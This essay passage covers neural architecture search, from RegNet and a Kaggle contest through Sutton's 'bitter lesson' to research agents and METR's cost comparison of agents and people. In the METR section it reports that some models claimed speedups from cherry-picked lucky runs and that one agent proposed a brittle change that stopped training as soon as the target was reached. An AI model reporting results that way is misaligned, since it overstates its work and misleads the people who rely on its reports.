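4. They plotted the best 20 networks and found that a straight line described their widths, so they made the line a rule.

The rule is

u_j = w₀ + w_a · j

where u_j is the width of block j before rounding, w₀ is the starting width and w_a is the slope. Rounding turns the line into a few steps, one for each stage. The final family, RegNet, has six free choices and about 300 million networks. It is so dense with good ones that trying about 32 at random is likely to find one.

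This still took computation. The researchers estimate that training 100 of these small networks takes about as much computation as training one standard ResNet-50. At the speed they report, training each batch of 500 networks takes roughly 20 GPU-days, and they needed several batches. But people read the plots and proposed the rules, some of which contradicted common practice. For example, the best networks had about 20 blocks whether they were small or large, although designers usually made large networks deeper.

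RegNet then beat EfficientNet, the best-known product of architecture search, in most size classes when both had the same training. At one of the larger sizes, RegNet had an ImageNet error of 20.1 percent, compared with 21.5 for EfficientNet, and was more than four times as fast on a GPU. EfficientNet was ahead at the smallest sizes. The shared training recipe was RegNet's own basic one, which may have favored RegNet, although the researchers tuned two of its settings for EfficientNet. With the longer and more elaborate training its creators used, the larger EfficientNet had an error of 16.7 percent. The difference in training was therefore worth 4.8 points, more than the 1.4 points gained from human design of the space.

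### A day against the experts at Kaggle

All these comparisons use benchmarks. *An End-to-End AutoML Solution for Tabular Data at KaggleDays*, by the Google engineer Yifeng Lu (2019), describes a live contest between Google's AutoML system and people. It was held that year in San Francisco, at an event for users of Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. The 74 teams had up to three people each, many of them highly ranked on Kaggle. They had eight and a half hours to predict manufacturing defects in batches of car parts from data on the materials and test results. Google's system led for most of the day and finished second by a narrow margin.

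According to Neurohive's *Google’s AutoML System Competed Against Humans In A Kaggle Competition*, Google's staff watched the system but did not intervene. The system prepared the input features, searched for an architecture, tuned the settings, selected models and combined them. This is good evidence that a program can do most of what a strong competitor does in a day with a clean table of data. Because the system handled all these steps, we can't tell from the contest how much the architecture search contributed.

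The contest also mixed human and automated work. A member of a rival team wrote in *how we arrived second at kaggle days hackathon* that his team ran automated tools for hours while its members built features by hand. He lists a second automated entry, from the company H2O, among the top five teams. He also says his own team came second, which conflicts with Google's account unless they refer to different rankings.

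The organisers had done the work that Negrinho assigned to experts when they chose the question, collected the data and decided how entries would be scored. A manufacturer would first have to decide what counts as a defect and whether measurements from last year's parts still apply. The short deadline also favoured a program that can try many models at once. With four weeks to work in a later Kaggle contest, people did somewhat better against the machine. BigDATAwire's *Google Adds AutoML to Kaggle* (2019) reports that AutoML beat more than 90 percent of daily submissions in that contest. That figure is impressive, but it includes beginners' attempts, and quite a few people may still have done better than AutoML.

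### Search spaces in 2026

Random search is still hard to beat. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a review, recommends it as a baseline and explains that it works well partly because usually only a few settings matter much. If only one of two settings affects accuracy, a grid of nine trials tests three values of that setting, three times each, while nine random trials test nine different values.

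*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) repeats the old comparison between evolution and random search on a new system, AgentNAS, which starts with a complete seed architecture and fills slots in it with alternatives. Across six tasks, ranging from images to language, evolution found the better network on three and random search on the other three. The paper concludes that the gains don't depend on using evolution and that the search space is probably full of strong candidates.

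Most of the credit therefore goes to the person or program that supplied the seed and the slots. For customers of Google's search service, the in-house team still supplies both. If a language model can do this instead, it will automate the part of the job that Le was still doing by hand in 2018.

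## Two readings of the bitter lesson

Le blamed limited computation for the human knowledge that went into his search spaces, and he hoped to need less of that knowledge. In March 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning at the University of Alberta, published a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of history that AI research as a whole is coming to rely less on human knowledge, whether researchers like it or not. The essay appeared two years after Google's leaders began saying that computation could replace expert designers, but it never mentions architecture search. It can be read as a defence of architecture search or as a reason to abandon it.

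### Sutton's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Computation keeps getting cheaper, at an exponential rate. Researchers usually plan as if they had a fixed amount, and with a fixed amount, human knowledge is one of the few ways to do better.
2. Building such knowledge into a program helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run the gains level off. The built-in knowledge even gets in the way, because it complicates the program and makes extra computation harder to use.
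4. Methods that can use any amount of computation then overtake it. Sutton names two, search and learning.

His examples come from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Chess researchers had tried to capture human understanding of the game, but a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In vision, hand-defined edges and features gave way to neural networks that, he writes, "use only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". He therefore accepts building in convolution, although it is a human idea about pictures.

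The writer Michael Nielsen points out that the chess program Deep Blue was a hybrid. It examined about 200 million positions a second, but it evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many drawn from expert knowledge of chess. Nielsen guesses that a program that learned only by playing itself would have lost to Deep Blue in 1997. He also complains that Sutton's claim about what is "ultimately" most effective gives no time scale, so someone choosing a method for the next five years can't tell from it whether to rely on knowledge, computation or both.

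The time scale depends on how fast computation gets cheaper. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton assumes a doubling every 18 months, or a hundredfold increase in ten years. At that rate, a search that needed a hundred times the computation of an expert's own experiments in 2017 would cost no more in 2027 than those experiments did in 2017. Prices may be falling more slowly. By the estimates given earlier, the Evolved Transformer search has become 4 to 12 times cheaper since 2019, whereas Sutton's rate would have made it 25 times cheaper.

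### A program in the designer's place

The case for treating architecture search as an instance of the lesson comes from the end of Sutton's essay. He argues that the world is too complex for researchers to describe by hand, so they should build in only methods that can find good approximations to it, and the search for these should be "by our methods, not by us". People discovered filter sizes and skip connections, whereas Zoph and Le's controller, which combines search with learning, is a method for discovering such things. On this reading, Dean's equation extends Sutton's lesson about knowledge of chess to AI researchers' own knowledge.

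But Sutton wants methods that keep improving as computation grows, and the searches of those years could do no better than the best network in their search space. That ceiling looks much like the plateau Sutton predicts for built-in knowledge, which people had supplied here by writing the list of options. AutoML-Zero removed most of those limits but needed trillions of trials to rediscover old techniques. A defender can answer that cheaper computation will make such open-ended searches practical. That may be true, but Nielsen's complaint about the missing time scale applies here too.

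### A bigger network instead of a better one

On the other reading, the lesson counts against architecture search, because the same computation achieved more when developers used it to train larger networks of a simple, human design. The main example is the Transformer, which Google researchers designed in 2017, within a year of Zoph and Le's first search. A Transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, an operation called attention gives each token information from the other tokens most relevant to it, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A large model repeats this layer dozens of times.

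Developers improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text. Nielsen quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who described OpenAI as making a "startup-like bet" on simple algorithms and large, simple architectures.

Suppose a developer has a computation budget B and spends a share s of it on a search. If the layout it finds needs only 1/g as much training as the standard one for the same result, the rest of the budget does the work of g(1 − s)B. The search beats training a bigger standard network only if

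g > 1/(1 − s)

A search that takes half the budget has to find a layout twice as efficient. If Dean's hundredfold is relative to a single training run, the search takes 99 percent of the budget and has to find a layout a hundred times as efficient.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured how fast small Transformers improve with more training computation C. The part of the loss that training can remove shrank roughly in proportion to C^(−0.093). Using a hundred times the computation removes about 35 percent of it, while making the architecture twice as efficient, which is equivalent to doubling the computation, removes about 6 percent.

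This calculation understates the value of a search that uses small trials, because the compute such a search needs doesn't grow with the final model. A search that uses half of one budget would use only 0.5 percent of a budget a hundred times as large, so even a tiny gain would make up for it. A single large training run of Primer, the Google network described earlier, may have saved as much compute as its search used. The casualty reading is convincing only if better layouts bring small gains, or if small trials can't identify the layouts that work best in large models.

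The two readings give different reasons for needing fewer network designers. If architecture search is an instance of the lesson, a company can let its designers go because a program does their job. If search is instead one of the methods the lesson argues against, hardly anyone needs networks designed in detail, and the company has little use for the program either. In 2017 Dean had hoped for both a search that would replace the expert and one large model for thousands of tasks.

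### How much the layout is worth

Gundlach and colleagues tested the value of design details by changing one component of a small Transformer at a time and measuring how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. They varied, among other things, how the network represents word order, how it rescales values between layers, and which rule adjusts its weights. Most of these choices changed the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Together, all the tested improvements since the LSTM, an older design for text, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7.

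They then trained networks of many sizes in three designs: a modern Transformer, a "retro" Transformer with four features set back to early versions, and an LSTM. As computation grew, the modern and retro Transformers improved at nearly the same rate, so the modern features gave a roughly constant advantage. But the LSTM fell further behind. It needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern Transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to the computation budgets of 2017 suggests the LSTM would need about 77 times as much.

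To divide the credit for gains that multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare logarithms:

share of change i = ln gᵢ / ln G

where gᵢ is the gain from one change and G is the total gain. For a model with a typical 2023 budget, they estimate that G is about 3,360.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and amount of training text | 3.7 | 16% |
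| The other changes they counted | 2.6 | 12% |

An earlier estimate attributed much less of the progress to the Transformer. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared 103 Transformers with 127 other models and estimated the Transformer's advantage at a factor of 7, out of a total gain of about 20,000. By the same formula, the Transformer's share is 20 percent. Gundlach and colleagues cite the same paper for a factor of 60, perhaps from a different version, which would raise the share to 41 percent.

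The 72 percent figure is the least certain of these. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million weights, so most of the factor of 352 is extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that more tuning might have helped the LSTM, which is a serious possibility because better training had already made the LSTM much better by 2019. They didn't test changes in training data either. Still, even 20 percent is a lot for a single design.

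These results support the casualty reading for details but not for architecture in general. Within the Transformer family, searching for a better layout might gain a factor of about two, while the choice of family may gain a factor of hundreds. People made that choice, and Zoph and Le's language search couldn't have made it because its search space contained only cells that read text one word at a time.

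A search with a wider space might have missed the Transformer's full value too. Gundlach and colleagues warn that improvements that grow with scale can look modest in small experiments, and that some designs may even do worse there. Between their smaller measurements and the budgets of 2017, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew almost tenfold, from a factor of 7.9 to 77. A new design whose advantage grew just as fast, but which started out half as efficient as its rival, would fail every small trial and still be nearly five times as efficient at the larger scale. Human researchers can make the same mistake, but a search that needs thousands of trials has to keep each one small.

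### Searching after training

Recent searches for large language models mostly look for networks that are faster or use less memory, and many start from a trained model. *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason for this. Developers make all the layers of a language model alike because this keeps training stable and makes the model easy to enlarge, but much of the network is redundant once training is over.

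Bercovich's team at NVIDIA took Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers. For each layer, they offered six versions of the attention part and nine of the feed-forward part, including leaving either out. This gives 54⁸⁰, or about 10¹³⁸, possible networks, far too many to train even a representative sample. Their program works on the parts instead:

1. It trains each cheaper part separately to imitate the output of the part it would replace. With 15 options in each of 80 layers, there are at most 1,200 parts to train, whereas training every combination of the two would take up to 4,320.
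2. It gives each part a score for quality.
3. A standard optimisation method picks the combination with the best scores that meets set limits on memory and speed.
4. The assembled network trains for a while to imitate the original model as a whole.

The resulting model produced text 2.17 times as fast as the original, fit on a single GPU and kept 98.4 percent of the original's benchmark accuracy. Its training used at most 45 billion tokens, about 0.3 percent of the 15 trillion used for Llama.

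In *Jet-Nemotron*, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025), also at NVIDIA, set out to reduce the computation needed for long texts. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work of ordinary attention, but only doubles the work of "linear" versions. Starting from a small trained model, their program learned which few layers most needed ordinary attention. The researchers then compared existing linear versions, designed a new one and ran a small grid search over its dimensions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the new design raised accuracy from 55.6 to 56.3 percent, and the grid search raised it to 58.1. The search therefore added more than the new human idea, although the layout it chose also had more weights. The finished model was up to 53.6 times as fast as a comparable one on very long texts. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their layouts may not be the best for a model trained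 from scratch.

In October 2026 NVIDIA used a search to fit a model into 24 gigabytes of memory. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a network in which 40 of the layers contain hundreds of small subnetworks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The search set how many of these subnetworks to keep in each layer and how wide to make them. NVIDIA's engineers themselves kept the parent model's layer types and cut the number of subnetworks used per token from 22 to 9.

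The whole compression took 128 GPUs about 64 hours, or 341 GPU-days, and the search ended after 8 billion of the 120 billion training tokens. If every token took the same amount of compute, the search used about 23 GPU-days, roughly a thousandth of what Zoph and Le's first search probably used, though on much faster chips. Before further training and a final compression of its weights, the smaller model averaged 54.7 on nine benchmarks, compared with 57.6 for its parent.

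Some searches need far less than this. According to its full title, *DASH* (2026) searches for mixed attention layouts "in Minutes on a Single GPU". *LLMForge* (2026) applies architecture search to language models for small devices. The goal is still sometimes better accuracy at a given size. In *Nemotron-Flash* (2025), a network found by search beat every rival design with 500 million weights by more than 1.2 percentage points on commonsense reasoning.

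In these projects, both readings are partly right, at different stages. Developers spend most of the computation on training a large, uniform network, as the casualty reading predicts. A search then does work that an engineer would otherwise do by hand. Search suits this stage because a computer can measure speed and memory, and the trained parent shows what each part should do. This evidence comes mainly from NVIDIA, which sells the chips that such models run on. The leading AI companies publish little about how they choose the layouts of their largest models.

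### Where the ingenuity went

Brooks replied to Sutton's essay about a week later in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere. People had designed convolution so that a network needn't learn from scratch that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks argued that learning would take many orders of magnitude more computation without it. People also put knowledge into training sets when they label them, and they design the architecture and the training procedure. He wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity and energy. Shimon Whiteson, a computer scientist at Oxford, made a similar objection in a series of tweets that KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) lists among the noteworthy criticisms.

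On the evidence so far, Brooks was right that the human work had moved. Architecture search seems to answer his point about architectures, since a program designs them, but people had to design the search spaces. In NVIDIA's projects, they also chose the parent model, the options and the training data.

Sutton can reply that it matters what researchers worked on. A better learning method can serve many problems and may gain from every increase in computation, while a rule about rooks is useful only in chess and doesn't become more valuable with more computation. In the Sequoia interview, he says the lesson leaves room for "fancy algorithms" as long as they scale with computation. On this reading, the Transformer's designers were following his advice.

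This reply risks counting any human idea that survives as a scalable method after the fact, in which case no evidence could count against the lesson. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest a fairer test, whether an idea's advantage grows with computation. By that test, the Transformer is an example of what Sutton has in mind, but most of the later refinements, though useful, are not.

Sutton also doubts that large language models are a clear victory for computation. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he considers them both an example of the bitter lesson and a counterexample, because they use enormous computation but depend on human knowledge in their training data. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) similarly asks whose knowledge this is. Sutton expects systems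 that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. If so, language models, the winner in the casualty reading, would become another casualty. He has a stake in this forecast because he co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such systems.

Sutton's recent remarks about network design are closer to Brooks's view than his essay was. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel asked him whether people were responsible when today's networks apply what they have learned to new situations. "The researchers did it," Sutton answered, by trying different things until something worked. He regards this as a gap that better methods should fill. One of his own, continual backprop, keeps adding units with random weights to a network while it learns, and ordinary training then shows which ones are useful. Like an architecture search, it generates and tests candidates, but it works inside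 one network instead of training a new one for every trial. Sutton told his audience at MIT that he couldn't yet show large-scale examples of the complete system he has in mind. He imagines that its core might take about five pages of code, so it would still require some design work.

Patel also raised the possibility, which the essay doesn't consider, that AI systems will become able to do research. The supply of researchers would then grow with computation, and careful hand-crafting might scale as well as anything else. Sutton was sceptical, pointing out that the game-playing program AlphaZero had improved on its predecessor by dropping human knowledge. But he also called the lesson an observation about a particular 70 years that need not hold for the next 70. His argument relies on computation getting cheaper while expert work does not, but research agents could make both cheaper.

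## Research agents that buy judgement with inference

A research agent is a language model that plans, codes and runs experiments with little human help. Unlike Zoph and Le's controller, it starts with whatever it learned about neural networks from its training text, which includes much of the published research, and it can study the results so far before it chooses the next experiment. This takes inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model, which AI companies sell by the token. A laboratory can therefore spend money on choosing experiments as well as on running them, which lowers the total cost if better choices save enough experiments.

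### The cost of proposing and the cost of testing

The cost of a search has two parts:

total cost = n × t + P

where n is the number of trials, t is the cost of running one trial, and P is the cost of all the proposals. The table works this out for the first CIFAR-10 search and for autoresearch, an agent that Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released in March 2026.

| | CIFAR-10 search | Autoresearch |
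|---|---|---|
| Trials | 12,800 | 700 |
| Cost per trial | $42 | $0.25 |
| Testing | $537,600 | $175 |
| Proposing | Under $1 | $210 |

The first column uses the higher estimate of 42 GPU-hours per trial, at $1 an hour. The second uses five-minute trials on a GPU that rents for $3 an hour. It also includes 30 cents per proposal for the agent's tokens, based on illustrative figures of 20,000 tokens read at $5 per million and 8,000 written at $25 per million.

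The two searches worked on different problems, and most of the difference between their totals comes from the shorter trials. But the controller's proposals accounted for almost none of its total, whereas the agent's may account for more of its total than the experiments do.

Suppose a cheap proposer needs n₁ trials to reach some result and an agent needs n₂, and each of the agent's proposals costs p. The agent is cheaper if

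n₁/n₂ > 1 + p/t

If a trial costs 25 cents and a proposal costs 30 cents, the agent saves money only if it reduces the number of trials by a factor of more than 2.2. If a trial costs $42, a reduction of less than 1 percent would pay for the same proposals. The agent could spend $42 on inference for each proposal and still break even by halving the number of trials. Judgement is therefore worth most when trials are expensive, and five-minute trials are close to the worst case.

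### Autoresearch

Karpathy's agent works on 630 lines of Python that train a language model with about 50 million weights. One turn of the loop runs as follows.

1. The agent reads the best version of the code so far, along with the results of earlier experiments, and rewrites it. It may change the architecture, the size of the network, the training method or any setting.
2. The new code trains a model for five minutes on one GPU.
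3. A separate file, which the agent may not edit, handles the data and the scoring. The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen. Lower is better.
4. If the score improves, the new version becomes the starting point for the next experiment.

The fixed time limit makes different kinds of improvement comparable. A change that speeds up each training step and a change that helps the model learn more from each step both improve the score after five minutes.

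Kahn (2026) reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, about one in 35. (At five minutes each, 700 runs would take 58 hours, so some probably crashed early.) Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model, which trained 11 percent faster. This result is better evidence than the original scores, because some of the best scores from 700 noisy runs will be due to luck. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, reported a 19 percent gain on a company model after 37 experiments overnight.

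Some critics said Karpathy had only rediscovered AutoML. He replied that the old neural architecture search was "totally useless by comparison" because his system was a language model that wrote arbitrary code, learned from earlier experiments and had access to the internet.

He was right about the arbitrary code. Nobody had to write a list of filter sizes for autoresearch, and Le had most wanted to get rid of that part of the job. Learning from earlier experiments is less new, because Zoph and Le's controller did it too. The critics were also right about the loop. Kahn cites an analyst who summarized it as one file to edit, one metric and a fixed time for each experiment, and Dean had asked for a numeric metric and quick trials in 2017. People still chose the model, the data, the score and the time limit.

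Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to work this way, with swarms of agents tuning small models and people "optionally" contributing at the edges. The most promising ideas would then be tested on larger and larger models. Gundlach and colleagues found that small experiments can miss ideas whose advantage grows with scale, and this plan has the same weakness.

### Agents against classical search

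If a language model's judgement is worth the compute used for inference, the model should beat a proposer without any judgement. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, ran this comparison on Karpathy's task. They gave each of nine methods 24 hours of training time on one GPU and repeated every run with three random seeds.

Most of the methods could change only 14 settings, including the network's depth, the batch size and several learning rates. A program extracted these settings from Karpathy's code, and the researchers chose the range for each by hand. Four of the nine were classical methods, random search and three that learn from earlier scores:

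- TPE models which settings tend to produce good scores and which don't, and picks new ones that look like the good group.
- CMA-ES draws settings from a bell-shaped cloud, then shifts and stretches the cloud towards the ones that scored well.
- SMAC trains a predictor of scores and uses it to choose what to try next.

Four more relied on a language model. Two were versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model to predict how settings will score. The third had a model propose new values for the 14 settings directly, and the fourth was Karpathy's approach, in which the model edits the code freely. The ninth, Centaur, was a hybrid. Most runs used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, and some used stronger commercial models.

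| Method | May change | Best score, average | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen | 14 settings | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| SMAC | 14 settings | 0.9778 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Agent with Qwen | Any code | 0.9814 | 12% |
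| LLAMBO with Qwen, better version | 14 settings | 0.9862 | 48% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| LLAMBO with Qwen, other version | 14 settings | 0.9882 | 61% |
| Agent with Qwen | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |

Karpathy's original settings score about 0.991. Inside the fixed space, the three classical methods that learn from their results clearly beat every method that relied on a language model alone. The agent that could change only the 14 settings barely improved on the starting point and did worse than random search. Its average step was about a seventh as long as TPE's, and it stayed close to where it began. LLAMBO, by contrast, proposed networks too big for the GPU's memory about as often as random search did, even though it had access to the full history of failures.

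Letting the Qwen agent edit the code freely improved its score substantially, from 0.9904 to 0.9814, although classical methods reached a similar score about four times as fast. With Opus 4.6, the code-editing agent reached 0.9770, which ties with TPE. Ferreira and colleagues say it still falls short, but the gap of 0.0002 is about a tenth of its standard error.

The equal budget covers training time but not inference. At the 30 cents per proposal assumed earlier, the 302 trials in an average Opus run would add about $91 of inference to the $72 of GPU time. The agent would then have cost more than twice as much as TPE for the same result.

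Centaur did best. CMA-ES proposes every trial. On 30 percent of trials, a language model receives the proposal, the position and shape of the distribution CMA-ES samples from, the five best settings and the last 20 results. The model can then override the proposal, and nearly always does. In one override, it replaced long attention windows with short ones, which need less memory, and rounded the batch sizes to powers of two, which suit the hardware. CMA-ES has no such information in advance, and it learns from the results of the overrides as well as its own.

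The model's proposals were not clearly better than the ones they replaced. In the run that the researchers examined closely, the language model chose 32 percent of the trials and produced 25 percent of the improvements. Qwen mainly made the results more consistent, reducing the spread between seeds from 0.0036 for CMA-ES alone to 0.0005. A model with 0.8 billion weights that chose only a tenth of the trials reached 0.9744, nearly as good as Opus choosing 30 percent. When Qwen-27B chose 80 percent of the trials, the score worsened to 0.9902.

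These results come from one small task with short trials, where judgement helps least. Karpathy counted internet access among his system's advantages, but these agents had none, and Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.6 with stronger models. Still, the comparison shows that in early 2026 a language model's knowledge was useful when added to an inexpensive search program but was a poor replacement for it.

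### Redesigning or tuning

An agent that is free to rewrite everything may still only adjust numbers. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *AI4AI-Bench*, a test with ten research projects that each train or modify a model in a different way. An agent has four hours on one GPU to improve a project's training algorithm. Its code then runs from scratch for up to 12 hours, and a hidden evaluator scores the result on a scale where 0.1 is the score of the project's original algorithm and 1 is the best possible outcome.

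Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 left the learning method unchanged and adjusted things such as settings, model capacity or training length. These averaged 0.126, while the 122 that changed how the model learned averaged 0.226. Ambitious changes sometimes made results worse, and more than two fifths of all attempts performed worse than the original code.

The test also gives the most direct evidence that more inference can improve an agent's judgement. Developers can set how much reasoning a model does before it acts. As that setting increased, the share of submissions that changed the learning method rose from 8 to 64 percent, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. At the lowest setting, the agents on average left the projects slightly worse than they found them. More reasoning didn't help every model, since the best single result, 0.288, came from Claude Opus 5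 at medium effort.

Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, reaches a more favourable conclusion from a much larger number of trials. Li analysed 10,469 experiments on recognising collisions in dashcam videos, which two language models ran over 27 days with Li's own tool. Differences in architecture explained 94 percent of the variation in results, and settings within an architecture 6 percent. Li concludes that the agents were doing real architecture search, but the evidence doesn't quite support this.

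But the 94 percent reflects the options available to the agents more than the agents themselves. Each architecture used one of six pretrained networks, one of five ways of combining information over time and one of four ways of summarising it, which allowed 120 combinations. One of the six networks had been trained on video and did far better on this task than those trained only on still images. All of the top 100 results used this network, which a random choice would pick one time in six.

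Li also compares the agents with random search. After 50 trials, the agents had a precision score of 0.985, against 0.965 for random search. However, the count starts after the last of several software bugs had been fixed, and by then the agents had probably seen the results of some 7,500 earlier experiments, while random search had no earlier results to draw on. The agents' judgement also didn't keep the number of trials down. The project ran nearly as many as Zoph and Le's first search, which was feasible because each trial took only about 18 minutes of GPU time.

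On ordinary tables of data, a language model's early lead can owe nothing to the model's judgement. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues, 2026) tested the common claim that a language model finds good settings almost at once. Its advisor reached 88.7 percent accuracy on the first trial, compared with 83.7 percent for random search, but that trial used a default that people had written into the program, and it ran before the program had queried the model.

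The model's own proposals then added 0.40 percentage points in cross-validation, which scores settings on parts of the training data, and nothing on held-out test data. When the researchers gave random search the same default, the model's lead disappeared after five trials. On one dataset the model stayed near the default, at 73.3 percent, while random search found settings that reached 82.4 percent. People had done the work credited to the program, as they had with the DARTS search space.

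### What a laboratory spends

OpenAI's own researchers have nonetheless come to rely heavily on agents. The company publishes how much inference they use, valued at the prices it charges customers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that the median researcher was using more than $600 a day by mid-August, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, read the chart as showing almost nothing in February and about $150 in June. The November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the median at $2,400. This fits an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that usage has recently doubled about once a month (Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) puts the heaviest users at $23,000 a day.

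If a researcher is paid $800,000 a year, as assumed earlier, $2,400 is about 70 percent of a day's pay. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, so its true cost is probably lower.

OpenAI also found that its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour in mid-August, up from less than one before June. That is about 25 agent-hours per person per day, as if everybody kept one agent running around the clock. Dividing $600 by 3.1 wouldn't give the price of an agent-workday, because $600 is a median and 3.1 is a total for the whole organisation, raised by the heaviest users.

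Neither number measures how much labour the agents replaced. In October agents completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate ranged by type of work from 79 percent for checking on training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI also pays for the failed attempts, and people have to identify which ones failed.

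Suppose agents attempt ten three-hour tasks and complete 46 percent of them, which comes to 13.8 hours of work. If a researcher needs half an hour per task to explain it and check the result, she saves 8.8 hours. If she needs a full hour, the saving falls to 3.8 hours for the same inference bill. Both figures assume that she would otherwise have done all ten tasks herself, but researchers surely give agents some jobs that aren't worth a person's time, such as watching a training run all night.

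Agents also do only part of the job. OpenAI found that very little of the text its agents produced was high-level planning, and that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. The company warns that the work agents can't do will take up a growing share of researchers' time and hold back progress. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also acquired much more computation, so agents don't account for all of the increase.

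Figures for Anthropic suggest that research labour can speed up much more than results do. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. It compares this with a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. The first figure is a self-report, and the second is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors considered most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Still, one would expect such a gap if new ideas also need experiment compute, which agents don't supply.

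### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR tried to measure the exchange rate between agents and people directly. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, because they quickly find the easy improvements and then run out of ideas. METR defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the two are equal. If a(x) is the percentage improvement that an agent achieves with x dollars, and people need k dollars for each 1 percent, the horizon is the amount x* at which

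a(x*) = x*/k

Below x*, the agent is the better buy. Above it, the same money achieves more if it goes to people.

METR's test case was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-weight language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Contestants cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026. To estimate k, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together made training 9.8 percent faster. It also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, then scaled those estimates up because they were lower than the contributors' own. The result was about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

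Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on inference and the rental of 32 GPUs. METR reran each reported improvement at least 40 times. The apparent gains by the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared in these reruns because the models had picked out lucky runs. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had made training about 1.5 and 1 percent faster, respectively.

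The horizons depend heavily on the value of k, which METR considers very uncertain.

| Assumed human cost of 1 percent | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in k changes the horizon of Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120, so no single row deserves much confidence. The true human cost is probably above $2,500, because the estimate leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. An agent that spends $10,000 on a 1.5 percent gain pays about $6,700 per percentage point, more than two and a half times the $2,500 estimated for a person.

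Experiments took 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, and inference took the rest. METR partly blames its own setup, which kept all 32 GPUs available to the agent continuously. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly different values of the same few settings. The two human contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all of their 25 records. One of them had spent about 20 hours on a single record, studying the model's behaviour until he had a hypothesis, and then three to five hours tuning it. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," one contributor told METR. In this contest, people used judgement to save trials, while the agents worked more like the searches of 2017.

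The contest's maintainer thought about 70 percent of the agents' ideas were good enough to accept. He rejected others as brittle, such as stopping training as soon as the model touched the target. He called the changes in general "mostly fiddling with knobs", but particularly liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which it had found by examining its own training logs.

METR's result applies to agents working alone, on a problem that people had already spent two years optimising. A person working with an agent might do better than either alone. The models tested are no longer the newest, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities in question are also getting harder to measure.

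### Borrowed ideas and new ones

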